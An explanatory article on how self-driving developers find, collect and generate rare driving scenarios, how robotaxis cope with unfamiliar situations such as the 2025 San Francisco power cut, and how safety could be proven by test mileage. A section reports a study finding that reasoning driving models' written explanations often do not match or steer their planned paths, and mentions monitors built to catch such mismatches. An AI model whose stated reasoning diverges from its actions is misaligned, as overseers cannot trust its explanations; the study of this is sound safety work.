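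Suppose a fallen rider appears in one scene in a million and the model always gets it wrong. Suppose the model also gets 1 per cent of all other scenes wrong, mostly in harmless ways. Fixing the fallen-rider failure would lower the average error by one in a million, while reducing the ordinary error from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent would lower it by 100 in a million. Training that minimises only the average error would therefore gain a hundred times more from the ordinary scenes, even if that improvement only made the ride slightly smoother.

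The way researchers measure error can also hide the danger. Naumann and colleagues counted a prediction as a miss only if it ended more than two metres from where the human driver went. If the driver steered 1.5 metres to one side to avoid the rider and the model predicted going straight on, the prediction would not count as a miss. More recordings wouldn't correct this, because the same measure would apply to every new example.

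Random and systematic failures can also produce the same average. If one system fails at random in one scene in a million, and another always fails when it meets a fallen rider, and only then, their failure rates are equal if fallen riders also appear in one scene in a million. But a rider who falls in front of any car running the first system will almost certainly be safe, while one who falls in front of any car running the second will not.

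Average performance still matters, because the total number of people a fleet injures depends on how often it fails and how badly. A system with several systematic failures could injure fewer people than human drivers do. Training on only the worst example would also be a mistake, since that example might just be mislabeled. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a compromise called scenario boosting, which concentrates on the scenario where the system performs worst on average across many variations. This would give the fallen rider much more weight, but only after a person or Mobileye's software had identified fallen riders as a scenario.

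## How are rare cases found, collected and generated for training?

Developers can give rare cases more weight in training only if they have recordings of them, and most of those recordings come from vehicles in ordinary use. Suppose a ladder falls off a van on a motorway at dusk, and the driver of the car behind brakes hard and steers round it. The car's cameras film the event, but its computer will soon overwrite the footage unless software marks it to be kept.

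### Following one clip

Engineers use software called a trigger to pick out useful moments in sensor data. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds that evaluate each moment by itself. A rule-based trigger checks raw signals such as braking force. A semantic trigger detects something a person could name, such as a ladder or a fire engine. An error-based trigger compares what happened with what the software predicted.

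The ladder clip would be saved if the car braked hard, or if the driver grabbed the wheel while a driver-assistance system was steering, which is called a takeover. *Are All Data Necessary?* (2025) lists takeovers, collisions and risky manoeuvres among the filters the industry uses.

The car may also run a model in shadow mode, in which the model receives the same camera images and plans a path but has no control over the car. Tesla's version saves the moments when the planned path differs from what the driver did, according to *Are All Data Necessary?* A developer can also run a new model in shadow mode alongside the one that is driving and save the moments when they disagree. If the shadow model planned to drive straight over the ladder, the car would save the clip even if the driver had steered too gently to trigger the braking rule.

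A disagreement between the driver and the model doesn't show which was right. For example, the driver may have swerved while reaching for a phone. The comparison also misses cases where both make the same mistake.

*A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026) points out that triggers have to run on the vehicle's own hardware without slowing anything else down. It proposes using a language model to turn plain-language requests into triggers, so that an engineer could ask for more data showing ladders, for example.

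After the upload, engineers search their archive for similar clips, because one ladder is too few to learn from. They then label the clips, using software for much of the work. Unlike the software in the car, this software can also use later images. What looks like a thin dark line at 80 metres is clearly a ladder at 20 metres, and the software can copy that label back to the earlier images. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a cycle in which models label new data automatically and other software checks the labels.

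The engineers train a new model with some of the ladder clips and hold back the rest for testing. If ten cars filmed the same ladder, all ten clips must go into the same group, or the model could pass by remembering that ladder from training. The engineers also run a regression test to check that the new model still handles the cases the old one handled. A model that now stops for ladders but also brakes for every strip of tar would fail this test. Waymo's school-bus violations, which appear to be linked to a software update, show why this step matters. If the model passes, the developer releases it, usually to a few vehicles first, and the triggers start collecting its failures.

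### Why most footage stays on the vehicle

Each vehicle that supplied data for *M4World* (2026), a model that generates driving video, has ten cameras, and each camera takes ten pictures a second at 576 × 1,024 pixels. At three bytes per pixel, a vehicle produces about 177 million bytes a second, or 637 gigabytes an hour, before compression.

Suppose compression shrinks this fiftyfold, to about 13 gigabytes an hour. At 10 megabits a second, uploading an hour of driving would take nearly three hours, while a 20-second clip would take about a minute.

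If a million cars each sent just one clip a day, and each clip took a minute to watch, the developer would need about 2,000 people working eight-hour days to watch them all. Reis and colleagues therefore also describe triggers that compare a new clip with the developer's existing dataset. The first clip of a ladder is more useful than the ten-thousandth, but the vehicle needs a compact summary of the dataset on board to distinguish them.

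Fleets differ in what they can record and in what can prompt them to save it.

| Fleet | Main advantage | A useful trigger | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' cars | Many regions, with human drivers to compare against | The driver takes over | Owners' privacy and data connections |
| Robotaxis | Full sensor sets | The car asks for remote assistance | Few cities |
| Dashcams | Long distances in ordinary lorries and vans | Hard braking | Often no side or rear view |
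| Job-site machines | Places that road vehicles never go | The machine gets stuck | Small fleets, often with poor connections |

Mobileye says that more than 8 million vehicles upload data to it every day, far more vehicles than any robotaxi fleet has. But robotaxis return to a depot, where staff can copy their recordings by cable, and their sensors cover every direction. A robotaxi can record an ambulance's whole approach from behind, while a forward-facing dashcam records the ambulance only after it has passed the car.

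### Waymo's search of 6.4 million miles

Once recordings reach a data centre, developers can search them with slower, more capable software. Xu and colleagues describe one such search at Waymo. Automatic rules selected 6,888 miles from 6,391,012 miles of driving, or about 0.1 per cent. Human reviewers kept about 30 per cent of those, leaving roughly 2,070 miles, the 0.03 per cent that Waymo counts as long-tail driving.

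The search sorts driving into 11 categories, including construction, cyclists, cut-ins, special vehicles and debris. The cyclist rules pick out riders who lose control nearby or travel in a group, and one of the construction rules picks out people in uniform directing traffic. Most of the rules use labels that Waymo's software had already attached to the logs, such as the positions and predicted movements of other road users. For the "spotlight" category, Waymo also used Gemini to search for particular unusual objects.

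Waymo has published 4,021 clips of rare driving situations, each 20 seconds long, for outside researchers. Training one simple model on the training portion of the clips raised its score only from 7.14 to 7.22 out of 10. The score is based on human ratings of possible paths.

The 0.03 per cent figure is probably an underestimate, because the reviewers saw only the miles the rules kept. If one in every thousand rejected miles was a long-tail mile, the logs would contain about 6,400 more long-tail miles, three times as many as the reviewers kept.

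### Marking clips out of ten

In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Gemini, a vision-language model, to select driving clips. The researchers, from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the driverless-car developer Motional, started with Motional's driving logs, which engineers had already filtered once. They cut the logs into more than 100,000 clips of 30 seconds. Gemini scored each clip using one front-camera image per second, on a scale from 1 (routine driving) to 10 (an imminent collision or an extremely unusual hazard).

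Experts reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed that about 82 per cent of them showed long-tail driving. Most of the 20,000 clips in the finished dataset scored 5 or 6, and about 80 (0.4 per cent) scored 9 or 10.

Waymo's reviewers confirmed only 30 per cent, but this lower rate doesn't show that Gemini is the better filter, because Motional's logs had already been filtered once and the two groups of reviewers defined the long tail differently. A filter can also get a high confirmation rate by passing only the obvious cases.

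Under Huang and colleagues' definition, an unusual object counts only if it made the vehicle do something, such as brake or change lanes. This usefully excludes the man with a disco ball who stays on the pavement, but it can also miss failures that developers need to find. For example, a car that passes a ramp closure sign without slowing could get a low score.

Gemini also drafted explanations of what the vehicle did and judgements about what it could have done instead. Experts agreed with about 85 per cent of the explanations and 76 per cent of the judgements. They corrected the errors and dropped the cases they couldn't settle, so the dataset may lack some of the most ambiguous scenes.

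Roadworks make up a large share of the dataset. When the researchers limited them to 20 per cent of the training clips, their model's planning score fell from about 73 to 68 out of 100. The limit also made the training set smaller, which may explain part of the drop. Still, the result is consistent with the suspicion that Waymo's closed-lane incidents were many different problems that look alike.

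### What the filters miss

Waymo's rules and Motional's scoring instructions find only the cases that somebody thought to describe. The rules might miss Koopman's construction worker with a hand on the stop sign, even if the perception software labeled everything correctly. They also depend on those labels. If the software mistakes a dark dog for a shadow, a rule that looks for animals on the road will skip the clip.

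Having a category for a rare case doesn't guarantee that the car will handle it. Waymo's published criteria include flooded roads and closures that change the route, and in 2026 the company recalled cars over both. The criteria show that Waymo had thought of these situations, but they describe a dataset for researchers, so they don't show what the company trained its own cars on.

One way to find rare cases without describing them is to keep the clips on which the model is least certain. In a test reported in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), adding such clips raised a driving score from 83.97 to 84.50, no better than the 84.66 reached by adding clips chosen at random. A method that favours varied clips reached 85.29.

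A model's uncertainty can be a poor guide to which clips to add to its training data. It may be high where more clips can't reduce it, as when predicting whether a driver will overtake a slow lorry. It may also be low where the model is wrong, as when it classifies a ladder on the road as a harmless line.

### Mobileye's Meteor

Mobileye's Meteor starts from a mistake the current model has made. Beforehand, a vision-language model writes a description of about 120 words for every clip in Mobileye's archive and scores the clip for properties such as rarity and visibility. The archive also stores clips, single images and individual objects as embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when the contents are similar.

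Meteor first proposes a cause for the mistake. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, the proposed cause is that the driving model relies on seeing a head, a torso and legs, and gives too little weight to people who are partly hidden. Meteor then writes search queries, such as "Torso visible, no legs" and "Feet hidden by car hood", and retrieves matching examples from the archive.

Meteor then checks whether the failure is reproducible by running the driving model on the retrieved examples. If the error is significantly worse than average, Meteor accepts the hypothesis and sends examples for training. Otherwise it treats the original mistake as a one-off.

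Meteor supplies the scenarios for scenario boosting, the training method that concentrates on the worst of them. In mathematical terms, the method looks for the model parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of [ max over *s* of E(loss) ]

where *s* is a named scenario and E(loss) is the average loss over many variations of it.

Suppose a model fails in 90 of 100 variations of a fallen motorcyclist and in 20 of 100 variations of a half-hidden pedestrian. Training focuses on the motorcyclist until the model fails in fewer than 20 of those variations, and then the pedestrian becomes the worst case. A lamp post mislabelled as a person has a failure rate of 100% by itself, but the rate falls to 1% when it is averaged with 99 lamp posts that the model handles correctly.

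However, the maximum covers only named scenarios. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that the long tail is "huge, but it is enumerable" with the right tools, which is the least certain part of their case. A failure that Meteor can't describe gets no special treatment, however often it occurs. Meteor must also detect that the model was wrong, which is difficult if the labels contain the same mistake.

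Developers who followed the formula literally would also keep working on a scenario that training can't fix, such as a pedestrian completely hidden by dense fog, because it would remain the worst one. This would take effort away from scenarios the model could learn, so developers would have to set such cases aside and handle them another way.

Mobileye's two posts about Meteor report no test results, such as the share of hypotheses that pass the reproducibility check or how much failures decrease after retraining.

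### Adding fog and snow to real clips

When the archive has too few examples, developers can generate more. Mobileye's Genario tool can repeat a scene at night or in snow. Nvidia has published much more detail about a similar system in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025).

Nvidia's system takes the road layout and the positions of other vehicles from a real recording. A language model rewrites the description of the scene, for example by changing sunshine to fog, and a video model generates footage that matches both the layout and the new description. The road layout and vehicle positions are unchanged, so the original labels still apply. The researchers made seven versions of each clip, with different weather or times of day, and a vision-language model discarded the 3 per cent with visible faults.

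The new footage changes how the scene looks but not how the traffic moves, so cars in the snowy version brake and turn as they did on the dry road. The added weather can also be unlikely for the location, as in one of Nvidia's sample descriptions, which puts snow on palm trees.

To find out whether the footage helps, the researchers trained a lane detector on 2,000 real clips, with and without added footage, and tested it on 2,800 other clips with varied weather. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are higher when the detector finds more of the real lanes and reports fewer false ones.

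| Training data | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Real clips only | 0.458 | 0.524 |
| Real clips plus simple image effects | 0.483 | 0.551 |
| Real clips plus generated weather | 0.506 | 0.572 |

Generated weather clearly helped, but ordinary image-editing software that adds rain or fog to a picture could achieve about half of the gain. The benefit also shrank as the amount of real data increased. In fog, it fell from 9.4 per cent with 2,000 real clips to 2.4 per cent with 20,000.

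The amount of generated data also matters. In a test of object detection on Waymo's public data, adding one generated clip for every two real ones raised the overall score from 0.446 to 0.459, while adding as many generated clips as real ones lowered it to 0.439.

### A truck full of trees

*M4World* addresses a case much rarer than rain or fog, a truck carrying large trees whose branches hide almost all of its body from a viewer behind it. The researchers found fewer than five clips of such trucks in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving.

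Researchers adapted their video generator using the few real clips they had of trucks hauling trees, mixed in equal parts with clips of ordinary driving so that it could still generate other scenes. They then generated 500 clips of tree-hauling trucks and added them to 50,000 real clips. A detector trained on the real clips alone found 1 per cent of the tree-hauling trucks in a test set, while one trained on the mixture found 69.7 per cent and performed equally well on ordinary objects.

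This is a large gain from 1 per cent more data, but the test set held only 99 labelled boxes, of which the detector found one before and 69 after. *M4World* doesn't specify whether those boxes come from real footage. If they do, they can show only a handful of trucks, and the generator may have learned from the same trucks.

A test with more common objects gave a smaller improvement. *SynthDrive* (2025) added about 40,000 synthetic A-frame signs and 20,000 warning tripods to a set of real driving images, and average precision on the rare categories rose by 3.5 per cent.

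### Scenes that no camera recorded

Developers can also build a scene entirely in software. *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a dataset that Nvidia made this way, with emergency vehicles, sudden cut-ins and pedestrians who cross along unusual paths. For each scene, the designers choose a map, the weather, the time of day and the behaviour of other road users. They can generate as many scenes with ambulances as they like, but the dataset covers only the types of situation they chose. Reis and colleagues judge real driving to be better than both simulation and generative AI for covering rare events, though they didn't measure this.

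Synthetic scenes are much more useful for training when they closely copy the real ones. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) tested detectors in a target region. One detector scored 48.8 out of 100 when trained on real data from that region and 40.0 when trained on real data from other regions. With synthetic images that included reproductions of the target region, it scored 45.5, but without those reproductions it scored only 29.4. A second detector did slightly better with real data from other regions than with the synthetic images, so the result depends partly on the model's design.

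A driving model that uses six cameras can't train on dashcam footage from a single camera. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the dashcam moved and then generates the missing side and rear views. These views are plausible but invented, because the footage can't reveal what the dashcam didn't see, such as a motorcycle out of view beside a lorry.

The researchers tested the idea with Nvidia's public releases, including its driving model Alpamayo and its driving dataset. Huang and colleagues list the dataset at 1,700 hours, far more than Waymo's long-tail collection, but don't count it as a long-tail dataset. A subset of it contains unusual situations.

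In simulated rare events, Alpamayo collided in 59 per cent of runs. Further training on 10,000 randomly chosen examples brought most of the improvement, cutting the rate to 11 per cent. Adding either Nvidia's unusual recordings or versions of them with generated side and rear views cut it to zero. Judging by the percentages, the test probably had only about 18 scenarios, so the drop from 11 per cent to zero means two fewer collisions.

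### When generated data added nothing

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* that many studies that found a benefit from generated data had given it an unfair advantage. In those studies, one detector was trained on generated images and then on real ones, for twice as long in total as the detector trained only on real images.

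When Zeng and colleagues gave the detector trained only on real images the same amount of training, it scored 38.4 out of 100. Detectors that also used images from five earlier generators scored between 35.4 and 38.1, although one of those results covered only vehicles. The extra training apparently produced most of the benefit.

Zeng and colleagues were promoting their own generator, which places 3D models of objects into real scenes. With only 420 additions to about 28,000 real samples, the score was 38.7, just 0.3 points above real data alone. These scores average over all objects in nuScenes, so they could hide a larger gain on a few rare ones, as in the tree-truck test.

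The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that better results on synthetic rare cases may not reduce risk on real roads, and that researchers have no standard way to check whether they do. Developers can test on real examples of the rare case, but they have few of them. With only four real clips of a tree-hauling truck, each clip used in the generator leaves one fewer for testing.

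## What can a machine do when it meets a situation it was not trained for?

A car will meet something absent from every training clip, even if its developer has searched the logs, generated scenes of snow and trucks full of trees, and retrained the model. More data can't help at that moment, but the car may recognise that the scene is strange, reject a dangerous path, slow down, stop or ask a person for help. Its operator may also have taken it off the road before then. All of these defences can fail, and in December 2025 cars' requests for human help contributed to traffic jams across San Francisco.

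### Leaving before the weather arrives

The simplest defence is to stop operating when conditions are about to fall outside the operational design domain (ODD). Waymo paused service in five southern cities because of flooding in May 2026, in addition to the route limits that followed its flood recall. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that it also paused service around San Francisco Bay at about 11 a.m. on 18 November. That morning a disabled Waymo was blocking a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes videos posted before the pause that show another Waymo stopped in a flooded crosswalk while drivers steered round it.

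An operator that waits for the first street to flood before pulling its cars off the road will already have cars in the water. Pulling them at every forecast of heavy rain will leave passengers without a ride on many days when nothing floods. Neither policy helps with an event that nobody forecasts, such as a fire in an electrical substation.

### Recognising an unfamiliar scene

A car on the road needs a way to detect that its training may not apply. One method turns each new scene into an embedding and measures how far it lies from the embeddings of the training data. Another runs several separately trained models and checks how much their answers differ. Both produce a score, and engineers must choose the score at which the car reacts.

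Suppose 100 in every million scenes are truly unfamiliar and each scene lasts ten seconds, so a million scenes take about 2,800 hours to drive. The detection rates in this table are invented.

| Setting | Unfamiliar scenes caught | Unfamiliar scenes missed | False alarms | Driving time per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95 | 5 | 10,000 | 17 minutes |
| Medium | 80 | 20 | 1,000 | 2.8 hours |
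| Strict | 50 | 50 | 100 | 28 hours |

On the sensitive setting, fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. Braking at every alarm would cause problems for the drivers behind the car, and asking a person each time would require a large staff. The strict setting makes the ride much more comfortable but misses half of the unfamiliar scenes.

An unfamiliar scene also isn't necessarily dangerous. A man with a disco ball on the pavement would get a high score but needs no response. Koopman's construction worker with one hand on a stop sign does need one, but might get a low score because every part of the scene is familiar.

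### Checking the sensors and the path

Different sensors can reveal one another's mistakes, as when radar detects a car that fog has hidden from the cameras. Waymo also uses its detailed map this way. An unlit traffic light is easy to miss at night, but a map that records a signal at the junction can show that something is wrong. These checks catch errors in what the car detects, so they couldn't have helped the car in San Antonio, which had detected the water but drove on.

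Waymo's cars also have separate software that can veto a path proposed by the planner. This software uses AI too, but it can be simpler than the planner because rejecting a bad path is easier than finding a good one.

But a check on the path relies on an accurate description of the scene. If the software has not registered that cones close a lane, a path between the painted lines at a legal speed will pass the check. Waymo described the layer in August 2026, and its cars entered closed freeway lanes that October and November. When the layer rejects a path, the car also needs another one, and if the layer rejects them all, the car has to stop.

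### When stopping is dangerous

A machine's usual last resort is to stop, which is often a good choice on a quiet street but can be worse than carrying on when it is on a motorway. A driver doing 65 mph who first sees a stationary car 100 metres ahead, and takes one second to react, needs about 90 metres to stop on dry asphalt. On a wet road the same driver needs about 135 metres, so they would hit the car.

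In November 2026 a Waymo stopped on railway tracks in San Diego as the crossing gates came down. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, citing the local station CBS8, reports that the two passengers got out and the empty car then reversed and broke through the gate. Nobody was hurt. The local transit agency is investigating why the car stopped there, and Waymo declined to answer questions.

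A stopped car may also be unable to start again. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that idling Waymos ran out of charge during holiday gridlock in San Francisco in July 2026 and blocked traffic for hours.

The term "minimal risk condition" does little to rule out bad stopping places. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for four years, including in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, that SAE's standard should set a minimum that a stop must meet to qualify. In his view, a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote help is at level 4. A car that just pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, is arguably only at level 3, which requires a person to be ready to take over.

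### Asking a person

A remote assistance agent might confirm that a junction is clear or suggest a way round a parked lorry. Waymo says its agents do not passively watch vehicles for signs of trouble, Interaksyon reports in *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. The car has to request help, so this safeguard does not work when the car fails to recognise a problem, such as when it mistakes a closed lane for an open one.

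Remote help also depends on requests arriving a few at a time. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If each request takes 30 seconds, the agents can answer 140 a minute. If every car sends a request once an hour, they receive only 50 a minute. But if a power cut makes 800 of the cars request help every four minutes, the agents receive about 237 requests a minute, and the queue at first grows by nearly 100 a minute. Keeping up would take about 120 agents, 50 of whom would have little to do on an ordinary day. Apart from the size of Waymo's fleet and its number of agents, these figures are hypothetical, but something very similar happened in San Francisco.

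### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from an agent before proceeding, and it waits until it gets an answer.

According to Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, the company detected some dark traffic signals as early as noon, and its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 p.m. it began bringing cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the number of confirmation requests rose well above normal, agents took longer to answer, and some of the waiting cars stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Mayor Daniel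 Lurie said he had asked the company's chief executive to take the cars off the streets.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo claimed the stoppage figures were confidential when officials asked for them on 9 January. Waymo published them three weeks later. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counted at least 63 retrievals, which agrees with Waymo's percentage. The SFCTA also stated that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this must refer to stops, since there were only 829 vehicles.

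Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Comparing that number with the 1,593 stops shows that the driving software could usually handle a dark signal, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because ordinary congestion and other drivers caused some of the stops. The extra check, which Waymo had introduced as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, caused much of the trouble.

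SFCTA reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Meanwhile, calls to 911 rose by 40 per cent, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises a Fast Company investigation. "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard," Sam Cooper of Waymo told a city hearing in March.

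Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That fits the timeline, since nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. Soon after the event, Smith suggested that the company may also have had a poor system for ranking and assigning requests once they exceeded the agents' capacity. Smith added that agents may have needed to free particular cars first because some robotaxis were blocking others.

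Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. This is a sensible way to handle a power cut, but it removes a human check at some junctions, and Waymo has published no figures on how the cars perform without it.

An earthquake would be harder for robotaxis to handle than the power cut. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. A car with no connection cannot send a question or receive word that its region is blacked out. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake.

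### Senator Markey's inquiry

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to disclose how often people help their vehicles, according to his office's report on their answers, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that number, outsiders can't estimate how large an emergency each company's staff could handle.

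Waymo was the only company with agents overseas. About half of its agents work in the Philippines and need a local driving licence rather than an American one. The companies' average one-way delays between car and agent ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its American agents and 250 for those abroad, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. Tesla and Aurora gave no figures.

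The report treats these delays as a serious risk but acknowledges that no research has established what delay makes remote assistance dangerous. The 300-millisecond limit it cites comes from research on remote driving, in which a person steers. A tenth of a second makes little difference when a stationary car is waiting for a yes-or-no answer, and the waits in San Francisco lasted minutes because there were too many requests. Delay matters more at Tesla, whose staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. At that speed, the car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

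Wrong answers from agents are more worrying. Every company assured Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo had passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an agent. The weakness in this safeguard is that a car requests help when its software cannot confidently choose an action, and the same software must then check whether the answer is safe.

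Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate the practice, though he accepted that remote assistance is not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup.

### Machines that can stop where they are

Stopping is easier for an excavator on a closed site. If its software detects something unfamiliar, the machine can usually lower its bucket and stay put, because no traffic is approaching from behind at 65 mph. The site's owner can fence off the area, keep workers outside while the machine moves, and send someone to look. If several machines got stuck at once, the wait for help would delay digging but wouldn't hold up an ambulance.

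The advantage has limits. A haul truck that stops on a mine's only ramp blocks every truck behind it, and a machine that halts with a load in the air creates a new hazard. Remote sites also often have poor network connections. Still, a site manager can plan for these cases. A developer at such a site can use a much more sensitive alarm than a robotaxi company can.

### How Alpamayo produces its reasoning and its path

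The defences described so far limit the damage when a model doesn't understand a scene. Developers of reasoning models hope their models will understand more scenes. A person who has never seen a sofa on a motorway still knows what a sofa is and steers round it. A model trained on text and images from many sources might do the same. Waymo makes a similar case for using vision-language models to interpret a police officer's hand signals.

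The best documented example is Nvidia's Alpamayo, a family of driving models that write a reason before they plan. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the first reasoning version. The system receives images from several cameras, the car's recent movements and a text prompt. A vision-language model then writes a short explanation that links a driving decision to its causes, such as slowing down because cones close the lane ahead. Nvidia calls this a "Chain of Causation". The training examples exclude vague advice to "be cautious" and causes such as sunny weather.

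A second network, called the action expert, produces the path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) sets out how it learns. Engineers take the actions *a* of a real driver and mix them with random noise ε:

*z* = (1 − *t*)ε + *ta*

When *t* is 0 this is pure noise, and when *t* is 1 it is the driver's actions. The network learns to predict *a* − ε, the direction from the noise to the actions. On the road it starts with fresh noise and takes ten small steps in the predicted direction, according to *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). This produces 64 pairs of numbers, one for each tenth of a second. Each pair gives the car's acceleration and how sharply its path bends. Simple geometry turns the pairs into a path 6.4 seconds long.

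The action expert can access everything the first model has stored about the scene, including the images, so it can plan a path without making much use of the written explanation.

Nvidia reports that Alpamayo-R1, which produces a path and an explanation for it, planned up to 12 per cent more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only a path. In closed-loop simulation, it left the road 35 per cent less often and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters. Further training, which rewarded the model when its explanation matched its path, improved that match by 37 per cent. The company also tested the model on city streets, where it responded in 99 milliseconds. These are the developer's own results, and they do not show how much the path depends on the explanation.

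### Do the words steer the car?

Researchers from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and several other universities tested how driving models handle rare situations in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*. Their dataset, KITScenes LongTail, contains 1,000 nine-second scenarios recorded in south-west Germany over two years. It includes roadworks, accidents, closed roads, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 kilometres an hour. A model receives the first four seconds of a scenario and an instruction, such as to overtake a truck, and plans the next five seconds.

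The researchers split those five seconds into two parts. For each part, a small language model classifies the steering and acceleration described in the explanation, giving four stated actions in total. A set of rules classifies the same four actions in the planned path. A scenario counts as fully coherent only if all four match.

A separate score from 0 to 10 measures the path. A path like the expert driver's gets 10, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed gets 7, a safe path that ignores the instruction gets 4, and a crash gets 0. Jerky or winding paths lose up to two points. The researchers also used a simple model of car motion to convert each model's stated actions into a path, and scored that path too. The table shows seven of the ten reasoning models.

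| Model | Fully coherent scenarios | Score of the model's own path | Score of its stated actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 4.69 | 4.30 |
| OneVL | 39% | 3.91 | 4.42 |
| AutoVLA | 29% | 3.13 | 3.90 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 2.15 | 3.49 |

Even the most coherent model failed to carry out at least one stated action in half of the scenarios. For eight of the ten models, the car would have done better by following the model's words than its planned path. The exceptions were the two Alpamayo models, which planned the best paths but were among the least coherent. When their words and path led to different scores, the path usually scored higher.

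Full coherence requires all four of Alpamayo 2's stated actions to match its path. On average, 56 per cent of them did, and if each action matched independently at that rate, all four would match only about 10 per cent of the time. So the 14 per cent figure doesn't mean that the path was unrelated to the explanation in the other 86 per cent of scenarios.

Tests that tampered with the explanation provide stronger evidence. When the researchers hid the explanation from Alpamayo 2's action expert, the path score went from 5.06 to 5.10, a difference within the normal variation between runs. When they made the Alpamayo models write nonsense, the paths got only moderately worse. This is probably because the action expert receives the images directly.

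The study also offers the developers some support. Three driving models without reasoning scored between 2.74 and 3.52, lower than all the driving-specific reasoning models except AutoVLA. But hiding Alpamayo's explanation did not lower its score, so the explanations it writes while driving can't account for its lead. Learning to write them may have improved how the model interprets a scene, or the lead may come from its size and training data. The study doesn't separate these possibilities. Its test was also open-loop, and its path score correlated only moderately with closed-loop results (0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement).

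The low coherence makes it hard for developers to use the explanation as a safety check. Software could raise an alarm when the explanation and the path differ, but with Alpamayo 2 a strict version would have sounded in 86 per cent of these scenarios, and the path was more often the better of the two. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) develops monitors for such mismatches and tests them on 150 pairs of explanations and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulation. None of the pairs is an example of pulling over, because the model rarely or never wrote an explanation that fitted that category. A car that needs to get out of traffic when its model cannot handle a situation may therefore have to rely on other software.

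## Can test driving prove that a system is safe?

Reasoning models, remote agents and software that rejects bad paths can all fail, so a developer needs to know how often the whole system fails. The most direct way to measure this is to drive the system and count its failures. This works well for minor collisions, which happen often, but deaths are so rare that counting them takes hundreds of millions of miles, and the software changes many times before the count is complete.

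### Three divided by the failure rate

If a car has a fatal failure at an average rate of *R* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *R*)^*n*. For small *R* this is almost exactly e^(−*Rn*). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below *R*, a developer needs a clean run so long that a system failing at rate *R* would manage it only 5 per cent of the time:

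e^(−*Rn*) = 0.05, so *Rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *n* ≈ 3/*R*

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

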